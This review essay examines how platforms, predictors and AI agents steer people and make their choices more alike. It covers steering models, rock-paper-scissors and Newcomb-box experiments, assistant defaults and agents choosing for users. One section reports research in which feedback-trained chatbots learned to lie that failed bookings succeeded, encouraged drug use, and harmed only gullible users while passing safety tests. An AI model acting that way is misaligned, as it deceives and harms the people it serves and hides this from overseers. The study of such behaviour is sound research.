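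Users know that some products are glossy but not which ones. A platform with enough data can identify them from the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar people, much as collaborative filtering uses similar people's histories. In the model, users don't realise that the platform has this information.

Suppose a user thinks that products A and B each have a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. Only bad products are glossy. The platform knows that A is glossy, so it knows A is bad. It also knows that B is not glossy, which raises B's chance of being good to two thirds. The user will pay 0.50 for either.

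If the gloss never fades, the user's confidence in A rises towards 67% because no bad news arrives, and the price rises with it. If the platform offers B first, there is a one-in-three chance that bad news will end sales of B and force the platform to start again with A at 0.50. The platform therefore offers A, and the user pays more and more for something worthless. If the gloss fades almost immediately, bad news about A is certain, so the platform earns more by offering B, which is also better for the user.

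Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra information helps users when the gloss fades fast enough and hurts them when it lasts long enough. It raises the platform's profits in both cases. If the platform knew no more than its users, the price would always equal a fair estimate of the product's value, and users would break even on average.

A larger selection can leave users worse off. With the probabilities in the example, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 58% with three products and 94% with ten. The paper proves that when gloss lasts and users have similar expectations of all products, adding a product to an already large selection harms them.

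In the model, users always buy what the platform offers, with or without the extra information. Steering therefore raises profit without making their purchases more predictable, contrary to Zuboff's account of why firms steer. The harm also depends on users being naive. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform might not be able to exploit its information.

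### How far a firm can move its users

Zuboff and Doctorow disagree about how much influence firms have. A firm's performative power, the largest average change it could cause in its users, is a measure of this influence. *Performative Power* gives the formula:

$$P = \sup_f \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),\,z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the set of users, $z(u)$ is what user $u$ does now, and $z_f(u)$ is what the same user would do if the firm took action $f$. The formula averages the distances between the two, regardless of direction. If two people have opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, moving both to 0.5 adds the same amount to the average as moving them to 0.3 and 0.7. We therefore can't tell from a firm's performative power whether the firm makes people more alike.

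A firm's power is at least as large as the effect of any single action it can take. The paper takes one such effect from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Showing an ad in the first position instead of the second added 0.48 clicks per 100 views to the second position's average of 2.3. That is a 21% increase, but only about one extra click per 200 views, and it concerns what people click on rather than what they want.

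Alternatives limit this power. If a recommendation is worth $100 to a video maker who could earn $80 on another site, the video maker will spend at most $20 on changing the videos to suit the algorithm. In the paper's model, if two platforms offer the same service and people always choose the less demanding one, each platform's power falls to zero. Personalisation increases this power because it lets a firm push each person to that person's own limit.

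Real platforms are rarely such perfect substitutes. People whose friends all use one network can't easily leave it and, according to the paper, people tend to stick with a single platform and can become addicted.

Competition also weakens the incentive to steer users through forecasts. In the previous section's example of two groups choosing between A and B, a single firm did best with an exaggerated forecast that 83% of the first group would pick A. If several firms forecast everyone's choices but each influences only its own equal share of users, each gains less from exaggerating. The best forecast falls to 79% with two firms and 76% with ten, and as more firms compete it approaches 75%, the level where ordinary retraining settles. If the firms collude, the best forecast returns to 83%.

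But competition removes only part of the influence. With many firms, 75% of the group still pick A, compared with 77% under a monopoly and 70% if forecasts had no effect. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff said that competition drives firms to produce better predictions and ultimately to intervene in behaviour. Both views can be right, because competition for advertisers gives firms a reason to steer users, while competition for users limits how much they can steer.

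### Learning whom to manipulate

Chatbot companies can also train their products directly on users' approval, which they can collect for free through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated ones.

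When all the simulated users were willing to reward bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book restaurants or travel with a tool that always failed. Users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it encouraged a chef to take heroin before a critic's visit, although the chef had previously overdosed.

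Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, and it learned to behave harmfully towards the gameable users and appropriately towards the rest. In one illustration, a man called Mateo had shouted at his deputy in the kitchen and snapped at his wife. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

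Training rewards the chatbot for treating the two groups differently, because giving everyone the same advice would lose approval from either the 2% or the other 98%. Averages over all users hide this difference. If the chatbot mistreats exactly 2% of users, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

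The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led to a subtler tactic. The chatbot tried to talk users out of booking, for example by suggesting that subtitles would be tiring at a film festival, instead of lying about the booking.

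The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gameable, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The notes also made those users unusually easy to recognise. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the chatbot could learn to recognise them from subtle differences in their first messages, though in some tests it was slightly worse at telling them from other users.

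## How people respond to being predicted

Most of the simulated users discussed so far react to what a system shows them without knowing that it predicts them. Real people often know or suspect it, and may change their behaviour for that reason alone. Some try to evade the prediction, while others comply with it, choosing as if the system already knew what they would do. Contrary to what one might expect, evading the predictor made a population more alike in a simulation, and people's choices became more divided in an experiment on compliance.

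### A population that learns to escape

Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023), in *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, simulated 40 agents on a random network with an average of about four neighbours each. In every round, each agent picks one of four colours and scores a point if none of its neighbours has picked the same one. A predictor guesses every agent's colour and scores a point for each correct guess. The game is zero-sum. Brinkmann and colleagues had in mind protesters who have to coordinate without a leader while the police try to anticipate them.

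Without a predictor, the agents' best plan is to find colours that don't clash and keep them, but an agent that keeps its colour is easy to guess. Choosing at random hides the next colour, but then agents avoid a clash only 42% of the time. The agents and the predictor are neural networks that remember earlier rounds and learn by trial and error over thousands of games of 20 rounds each.

Brinkmann and colleagues compared four predictors. The personal version trains a separate model for each agent, using only that agent's data. The shared version trains one model on all the agents, then uses copies of it to predict each agent's next colour from the past choices of that agent and its neighbours. The global version is a single model that takes the whole network as input and predicts all 40 colours at once. The random version guesses at random. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 games.

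| Predictor | Correct guesses | Agents that avoided a clash | Entropy of each agent's sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% (chance) | 85% | 2.1 |
| Global | 46% | 69% | 2.7 |
| Personal | 40% | 58% | 3.6 |
| Shared | 24% | 65% | 4.3 |

The entropy measures how varied an agent's runs of four consecutive colours are. All three learning predictors made coordination harder, but the agents became unpredictable only to the shared one. It started out about as accurate as the others, then fell to chance level after the first 1,000 games. The agents' points minus the predictor's came to 41 per 100 choices with the shared predictor, 23 with the global one and 18 with the personal one.

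The agents also became more alike under the shared predictor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their colour sequences differed, fell from 15.4 in the first 1,000 games to 4.1 in the last 1,000. It stayed fairly stable under the other predictors.

### Why escaping made the agents alike

At the start, one agent might always choose red and its neighbour always green. Each is easy to predict, and they have nothing in common. By the end, both use a similar, wide mix of sequences, and the predictor can't predict either. Their patterns over time are alike, but they still try to avoid choosing the same colour in the same round. No agent copies the others or defers to the predictor.

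Brinkmann and colleagues say the reason for this alignment is unclear, since one might expect agents to escape prediction by becoming more different from each other. Part of the reason may be mathematical. An agent can be predictable in many ways, such as always choosing red, always choosing green or alternating between the two, but it is completely unpredictable only if every sequence is equally likely. Agents that approach this limit must therefore come to resemble each other.

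This can't be the whole explanation, because the personal predictor also raised entropy without making the agents much more alike. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a shared predictor, which can't adapt to individuals, concentrates on habits that are common in the population, such as repeating a colour. All the agents then have a reason to drop the same habits.

The agents avoided clashes 65% of the time, far above the 42% that random choices would give, so their sequences must still have contained some order that helped them coordinate. The entropy of 4.3 is also well below that of random colours, which is 8 in bits or 5.5 with natural logarithms. A better predictor might therefore have found patterns that this one missed.

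The direction of the fall in divergence is more informative than its size, which is hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the measure can't exceed 5.3 bits for 40 agents, so a value of 15.4 must be on some other scale.

The results also depended on how fast the networks learned. When they learned faster, the predictors no longer differed in accuracy, and agents became more alike under the personal and global predictors too. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that their findings may hold only for systems that adapt at an intermediate speed. They studied one small game without human players. Its agents lost points whenever the predictor guessed correctly, whereas a listener usually loses nothing when a music service correctly guesses the next song.

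### Can people do the same?

People find it hard to escape a predictor even when they have good reason to. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that looked for patterns in their play. The researchers told 48 of them that the computer would do this and that they had to be as random as possible to win. They told another 51 only to try to win.

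They measured randomness by testing how far a compression program could shorten each student's sequence of moves, since repeated patterns make a sequence easier to compress. During the game, both groups' moves were on average about as random as the output of a random-number generator. Their sequences were less random before and after the game, when they were only asked to produce a random sequence. Competition therefore made people more random, but the warning had no detectable effect.

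Even so, only 4 of the 48 students who were warned beat the computer, and only 3 of the 51 who were not warned. A perfectly random player would have won nearly 40% of games, even allowing for the free points the computer got when players responded too late or pressed a wrong key. The compression test may have missed the patterns that made the students predictable, because it used only their moves, while the computer also used their reactions to wins, losses and ties. Someone who usually changes their move after a loss can produce a sequence that looks random on its own but is predictable to an opponent who knows the results.

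Heads-or-tails games give a similar result. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes an algorithm that beat 27 of 30 volunteers. In both experiments, the computer played one person at a time and adapted to that person. The closest comparison in the colour game is therefore the personal predictor, which the simulated agents didn't fully escape either.

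### Acting as if the AI already knows

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* tested the opposite response in experiments using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Participants could take two boxes or only one of them. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers explained that the contents were already fixed. Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

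The AI was fictitious, and no algorithm made any predictions. In the comparison groups, a random device filled Box B instead. Another experiment used hypothetical situations. In one, a job applicant waiting to hear from a company decides whether to accept an interview elsewhere. The applicant knows that the company has already rejected anyone it predicted would accept one. The table shows how many people gave up the guaranteed benefit, which in the job example was the other interview.

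| Experiment | Participants | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, first experiment | 200 | 26% | 41% | Not tested |
| Boxes, second experiment | 601 | 15% | 45%, or 42% after a chat with the AI | Not tested |
| Hypothetical situations | 303 | 11% | 27% | 37% |

The chat made no significant difference, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to make people feel understood and predicted. A human expert had a stronger effect than the AI, so AI was not uniquely influential. Some participants said they found predictions more acceptable from human experts.

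Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If $p$ is the chance that the prediction is right, taking only Box B brings $3p$ dollars on average, and taking both brings $1 + 3(1-p)$. Box B alone is better if $p$ is above two thirds. But participants in the second experiment estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and the estimates of those who took one box were not significantly higher than those of people who took both. The researchers suggest that people who took one box saw a closer link between what they expected to do and what they did.

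Their comments suggest that some of them were defying the AI rather than complying with it. One wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." Someone who expects the AI to have predicted the safe choice may take only Box B to defy it, which is the same choice made by someone who trusts it. If they are right about the prediction, Box B is empty and they get nothing. The published comments are only examples, so the share of people who were complying is unknown.

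The choices in this experiment also became less uniform across the group, even if predictions narrowed the futures that individuals considered, as the researchers argue. With the random device, 85% took both boxes, so two people picked at random would have made the same choice 74% of the time. With the AI, participants split almost evenly, and two people would have made the same choice about 51% of the time.

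### How a fixed forecast became more accurate

A final experiment, with 201 people, repeated the box task for five rounds. For half the participants, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both. Participants learned the prediction and the result after each round, but the researchers did not tell them that the prediction would never change. Over the five rounds, accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

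The whole increase came from the group that the AI always expected to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they could earn money only by taking Box A as well. By the fifth round, only 31% still took Box B alone. The forecast was self-fulfilling in this group mainly because it determined the payoffs. Anyone who noticed that Box B was always empty would have had the same reason to change if a broken machine, rather than an AI, had caused it.

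In the other group, Box B always held $3, so taking both boxes would have paid $4. About half the participants still took only Box B in the fifth round. This is harder to explain by the payoffs, but it may have been sensible if they believed the AI was learning from their choices. They could have feared that taking both boxes once would leave Box B empty the next time.

### When the predictor is hidden

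People who don't know that a predictor exists can respond only to the effects of its forecasts. If those effects harm them, they may still become less predictable, like the students in the rock-paper-scissors game who had no warning but kept losing points. They have no such reason to change when a hidden prediction only leads to a song they enjoy.

Users usually have theories about how a recommender works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether these theories change behaviour. They had 750 people listen to songs on a custom-built music player and gave them different descriptions of its algorithm. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player offered, but participants who read that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly tracked listening time. People also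 behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were trying to influence those recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing mode. Others ignored songs they liked, to avoid getting too many of the same kind. These users adjusted the evidence the predictor would learn from because they wanted it to work well for them, which is different from obeying its predictions or trying to defeat it.

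This kind of adjustment weakens the assumption, common in simulations of retraining, that a click or a play reflects only the item's appeal and its place on the list. It could also make users look more different from one another than they are. Cen and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate what distinguishes them from others so that the recommender will recognise their tastes. This particularly affects people with minority tastes. A jazz fan who also enjoys chart hits might skip the hits to keep getting jazz, and the platform would then record a narrower taste than the fan has.

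### When its interests oppose the user's

People have the strongest reason to mislead a predictor when it uses what it learns against them or decides whether they get something they want. How they respond depends on how much they know about the rule it uses and how hard it is to change their behaviour. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured both in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders do to calculate credit scores. They offered participants money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

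Standard prediction methods performed 23% worse on average when participants knew the details of the rule than when it was secret. People changed behaviours that were easy to change, such as how many texts they sent, more than those they had less control over, such as how many calls they received. Björkegren and colleagues used these differences to design a rule that relied less on behaviours that were easy to fake, and disclosing that rule reduced performance by only about 8%.

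Evading prediction can make people alike, either because they all imitate the same profile or because they all choose at random in the same way. In the Kenyan experiment, evasion meant imitating a particular kind of person. If everyone wants the app to classify them as a high earner and knows that high earners send many texts, everyone has a reason to send more texts. Their phone records may become more alike while their incomes differ as much as before, which would make the records less informative about income. In rock-paper-scissors, players who became completely unpredictable would all choose each move a third of the time.

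People may also imitate a profile that they assume the system prefers. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study, they rated their analytical approach at 5.42 out of 7 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human one and 5.85 with an AI. The difference between AI and human assessors disappeared when participants first had to think of reasons their assumptions about the AI might be wrong.

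According to Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), candidates presented a "potentially more homogeneous" version of themselves. The word "potentially" is justified because a higher average doesn't mean a smaller spread. If everyone's score rose by 0.4 points, candidates would differ from each other as much as before. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, Emanuel de Bellis goes further and says that people become "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". The studies support "analytical", but they did not test whether candidates' later behaviour became easier to predict.

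### When the forecast is public

A published forecast can make itself come true or prove itself wrong, depending on whether people gain from doing what others do. Many drivers will take the tunnel if they hear that everyone will take the bridge, but most guests will dress up if they hear that everyone will wear formal clothes. People in the box experiments did not see the forecast before they chose, so those experiments provide little evidence about the effects of published forecasts.

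The closest evidence on individuals is a 2023 finding by Bauer and colleagues, reported in the review *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). People who saw an algorithm's score for them tended to adjust their behaviour towards it, even when the score was wrong. If this is common, predictions could make people more or less alike, depending on whether everyone gets the same one. Telling all students that they are likely to do well in mathematics would push them the same way, but telling half of them instead that they are better at languages would push the two halves apart and might make both easier to predict.

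A wrong forecast can also cost the predictor its influence. In the cooperation game designed by Góis and colleagues, each agent's trust $\tau$ in the public forecasts depends on their past accuracy:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau L_f}{\tau L_f + (1-\tau)L_o}$$

where $L_f$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbours did, and $L_o$ is the probability that the agent's own expectations gave to it.

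The earlier example of three agents in a chain shows how a predictor can use up the trust placed in it. The middle agent cooperates only if it expects exactly one of its two neighbours to cooperate, so the predictor has to mislead it to get all three to cooperate.

Suppose the middle agent has 50% trust in the forecast and privately expects each neighbour to cooperate with a probability of 80%. With a cost of 0.3 and a risk of 0.5, it cooperates if it sees more than a 60% chance that its help will be decisive. The predictor announces a 100% chance that one neighbour will cooperate and a 10% chance that the other will. The chance that help would be decisive is 90% according to the forecast and 32% according to the agent's own expectations. The average is 61%, so the agent cooperates.

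Both neighbours then cooperate too. The forecast had given this a probability of 0.10, and the agent's own expectations had given it 0.64, so the agent's trust in the predictor falls from 50% to about 14%. At that level, no forecast about the neighbours will lead the middle agent to cooperate again until the predictor regains its trust. Góis and colleagues find that, in this chain, the predictor's best strategy for the group's welfare can make trust rise and fall repeatedly.

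If people's trust in a public predictor depends on its accuracy, the predictor can therefore mislead them for only a limited time, even for their own good. But this does not protect them from a harmful forecast that comes true. If the predictor keeps forecasting that all three agents will defect, it is right every time, and trust in it approaches 100%.

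## AI assistants that write and choose for people

People who ask an AI assistant to write an email or book a restaurant rarely explain exactly what they want, so the assistant has to fill the gaps. The safest guess about someone it doesn't know is that they want what most people want, and this can make people more alike even though the assistant ranks nothing. Agents that run such errands are already consumer products. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, and the company opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

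### The default and the effort of explaining

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, turn this guess into a mathematical model. Each user has a preference $\theta$ for how a piece of work should turn out, such as the length of a summary or the political slant of an article. Preferences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. The AI knows the distribution but not what any particular user wants. The user sends a message $s$, which is the true preference plus some noise, and the AI returns

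$$k\,s + (1-k)\,\mu$$

The weight $k$ is between 0 and 1 and increases with the effort the user puts into explaining what they want through longer prompts, examples or corrections. A user who explains nothing gets the default output, $\mu$.

Users choose how much to explain by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{output}-\theta)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-k}$$

The first term is the fidelity error, which measures how far the output is from what the user wanted. The second is the effort of explaining, weighted by $\lambda$. A perfect explanation would take infinite effort, so users always give an imperfect one. They can also do the work themselves for a fixed amount of effort and get exactly what they want.

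Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation and $\lambda$ are both 1, and everyone uses the AI. The formulas then give these results for users at different distances from the mean:

| User's preference | Weight on the user's message | Average output | Fidelity error | Cost of explaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
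| 2 | 78% | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

Everyone within 0.87 standard deviations of the mean, or 61% of users, takes the default. Their outputs are identical, and anyone could predict them without knowing who the users are. People with rarer preferences tell the assistant more about what they want, but on average their output is still closer to the mean than they wanted. Across all users, the variance of the outputs is about 0.53, compared with 1 for the preferences.

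The user at 0.8 gets a worse match than the user at 2. Castro and colleagues point out that output changes most for people who are just ordinary enough to find the default acceptable, rather than for the most ordinary or the most unusual people.

If working alone means a loss of 1, the user at 2 will work alone, because using the AI means a total loss of 1.12. Everyone more than about 1.45 standard deviations from the mean, or about 15% of users, will do the same, which restores some of the lost variety. Nobody in this version is worse off than without the AI, since anyone can ignore it. Outputs become more alike because people save effort, and variety itself has no value in the model.

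The default also gives whoever trains the AI some influence. If the default leans slightly to one side, everyone who accepts it leans the same way. Castro and colleagues show that a small lean hardly changes users' average loss, because nearly as many people gain from it as lose. A company that looked only at user satisfaction could easily miss the lean.

### Retraining on the output

The outputs may become training data for the next AI, much as a recommender retrains on choices it has influenced. The next AI then underestimates how varied people's preferences are and gives less weight to unusual requests. As a rough example, if it modelled preferences as normally distributed with a variance of 0.53, the same message from the user at 2 would produce an average output of 1.31 instead of 1.57. The user would have to explain more to get the old result. Some users decide this isn't worth the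 trouble, which narrows the next round of training data further.

Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral" if the variance eventually falls to zero. Whether it does depends on the people with the rarest preferences. They prove that if everyone uses the AI and all preferences lie within some fixed distance of the mean, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no such limit, some people always find the default bad enough to keep explaining their preferences, so the outputs never become identical, though their variance may still shrink towards zero. If extreme preferences are common enough for their variance to be infinite, the outputs' variance stays infinite too. For the normal distribution in the example, Castro and colleagues believe that the spiral occurs but haven't proved it.

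The outputs can also gather at several points on the way, so that people sort into a few camps. In the simulations, the second AI's picture of the population has a spike at the default and a smaller peak on each side, and these peaks attract users with similar preferences.

One of three things that counter the spiral is making it easier for people to explain what they want, for example through saved instructions. Variety can recover completely if the effort of explaining falls fast enough. But if it falls too slowly and preferences are bounded, the outputs can become identical first. After that, messages no longer affect the AI's output, so making them easier to write doesn't help.

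Another protection is people's ability to work without AI. As the AI gets worse at meeting unusual requests, people with unusual preferences go back to working alone, and their work adds variety to the next AI's training data. That AI meets their requests better, so they start using AI again. In the simulations, variety falls and recovers in cycles, and Castro and colleagues prove that it never disappears. This protection weakens if people with unusual preferences lose the skill to do the work themselves.

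Developers can also add human work to the training data, and whose work they add matters more than how much. The variance settled at 0.57 when 1% of the data came from people with the most extreme preferences, but at only 0.05 when 50% came from people near the mean, because the AI already produced that kind of output.

The spiral is less certain than the first round of shrinkage. The basic version assumes that each AI learns only from the latest outputs, but real developers can keep older human text in the training data. Castro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that models don't collapse when AI-generated data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them.

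### Evidence from writing

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments that support the first round. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a language model made argumentative essays less varied across authors, and Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), style tends to converge even when people use models from different companies.

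Trends in published writing are harder to interpret. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports on classifiers trained to identify scientific authors' native languages from their English. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the years before neural machine translation and the years after language models arrived. Most of the fall came before language models, so something else had started it, and the later part was not statistically significant. The classifiers' scores fell by more than this when language models rewrote the texts, so language models can remove signs of an author's native language.

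### Letting an agent choose

Users can still change an email that an assistant drafts, but an agent that buys a book has already made the choice for them. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's in two studies. It measured distinctiveness, meaning how unpopular the chosen items were with people in general, and two kinds of diversity within one person's choices. Topical diversity was the entropy of the categories, such as sport or music, and psychological diversity was how much the items differed in character.

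The first study used the Facebook records of 1,000 Americans. The researchers grouped 100 pages that each person followed into 50 pairs and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. It did this both as a generic agent, with no information about the person, and as a personalised agent, which was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

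Both agents favoured popular pages. Compared with random choice, distinctiveness was 0.21 standard deviations lower with the generic agent and 0.08 lower with the personalised one. Topical diversity was also lower, by 0.21 with the generic agent and 0.31 with the personalised one. These effects are small, but the agents could only choose among pages the person already liked, which limited their influence. People forced to choose between two favourites might also have preferred the popular one, and a random baseline can't account for that.

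In the second study, which had a better comparison, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from 150 films, and did the same for books and podcasts. The order in which the site displayed the items barely affected how distinctive or diverse their choices were, even when an AI had arranged the items for that person. Delegating the choice to AI agents made much more difference. The agents, which ran on GPT-5-mini, chose the same number of items from the same catalogues, either all at once or one at a time. The table shows the difference from people's own choices, in standard deviations.

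| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Psychological diversity | Topical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Summary of the person's ChatGPT history | All at once | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Summary of the person's ChatGPT history | One at a time | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| The person's choices in that catalogue | All at once | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
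| The person's choices in that catalogue | One at a time | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Both | All at once | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The generic agent picked items that were far more popular than the ones people picked, but it covered a wider range when it chose them all at once. Most personalised agents picked less popular items than people did, and several narrowed the range.

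Choosing one item at a time reduced diversity in every case. An agent that picks twelve films together can balance the list, while one that picks them one by one can take the safest option each time. The loss was largest when the agent worked from the person's choices in the same catalogue, because each new pick was added to the record that guided the next. In Matz and colleagues' figures, choosing one at a time also made the generic agent less distinctive, but it made the agent that had only the person's choices in the catalogue more distinctive. The second result doesn't fit their statement that choosing one at a time worsened the loss of distinctiveness. The agent with both sources of information lost almost nothing on any measure when it chose all the items at once.

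Most personalised agents also failed to reproduce differences between people. Participants who made unusual or varied choices were generally no more likely than others to have agents that did the same. The main exception was the agent that was given the participant's choices from the same catalogue, particularly when it made all its choices at once.

The popularity of people's choices is an imperfect measure of how alike those choices are. If an agent gave all 348 participants the same ten obscure films, their choices would count as highly distinctive, although their lists would be identical. The generic agent got the same request for everyone, apart from the number of items, so its lists probably overlapped heavily. The Jaccard index between participants' lists would show whether the personalised agents kept those lists different.

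When people shop through the same AI agent, their purchases also depend on the decisions of the company behind it. In the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), different AI models choosing from the same products produced very different market shares. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, adds that agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. People who use the same agent could therefore switch brands together after an update, even if their preferences stayed the same.

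Personalisation can also narrow conversations. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested five language models with and without those chats as context. The context made four of the models more agreeable. It increased mirroring of a user's political views only when the models could infer those views from the chats. Such mirroring keeps people close to their own views, so it is more likely to preserve differences between people than to remove them.

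### AI agents in human groups

Agents can also influence people just by taking part in a group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 with different mixes of people and language-model agents. In each of 40 rounds, the members formed random pairs and described the same abstract shape in one sentence. Each then saw their partner's sentence and a similarity score, which determined how much the human participants earned. The people knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones.

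| Agents | People | Average similarity of final descriptions | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | 39% |

When there were only a few agents, they went along with the people and slightly strengthened agreement. Agreement weakened with eight or twelve agents and returned with 18. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. With three agents, the common vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit", but with 18 it consisted of words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

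Chen and colleagues attribute the pull to how similar and consistent the agents were. All the agents ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were more alike than people's, and the agents changed their descriptions less from round to round. When the researchers used a weaker, less consistent model for the eight agents, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 because people converged more among themselves.

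Part of the pattern comes from the measure, which averages over all pairs in the group. The two groups with the most mixed pairs (one person and one agent) scored lowest. In the group with 18 agents, 55% of the pairs are two agents and only 5% are two people, so a high score there is weak evidence that the people agreed. There was also only one group at each proportion of agents.

After the game, participants looked at some of their exchanges and rated how willing they would be to adopt their partner's description. In the groups with up to twelve agents, they were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents, they were more willing if they thought so, but they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did.

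Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity rather than persuasion, since people were more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to conform. With 18 agents among 23 possible partners, a person could expect to meet an agent in about 78% of rounds, compared with about 13% in the group with three agents. To earn money in the group with 18, people had to write what an agent was likely to write, whether or not they thought it was a good description.

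## What tests on real platforms show

Most of the simulations predict that collaborative filtering makes people's choices more alike, but their results differ on whether it narrows the range of each person's choices. Platforms can test for both effects by giving randomly chosen users a different recommender, or none. Two large experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other.

### Shopping and podcasts

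Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 with 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer. On each product page, a little over a tenth of visitors saw a panel of items that viewers of the product had also viewed, a similar share saw a panel of items that its buyers had also bought, and the rest saw no panel.

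Both panels concentrated sales. With purchase-based recommendations, the five best-selling product subcategories accounted for 14.5% of purchases, against 10.0% without recommendations. Individual customers' purchases did not become less varied, and more customers bought from several subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the panels helped people explore but sent similar people to the same products. Niche products sold more but lost market share because popular products gained more. This is the diversity paradox that several simulations produce. The evidence on individual variety is weak, however, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and most of them bought a single item.

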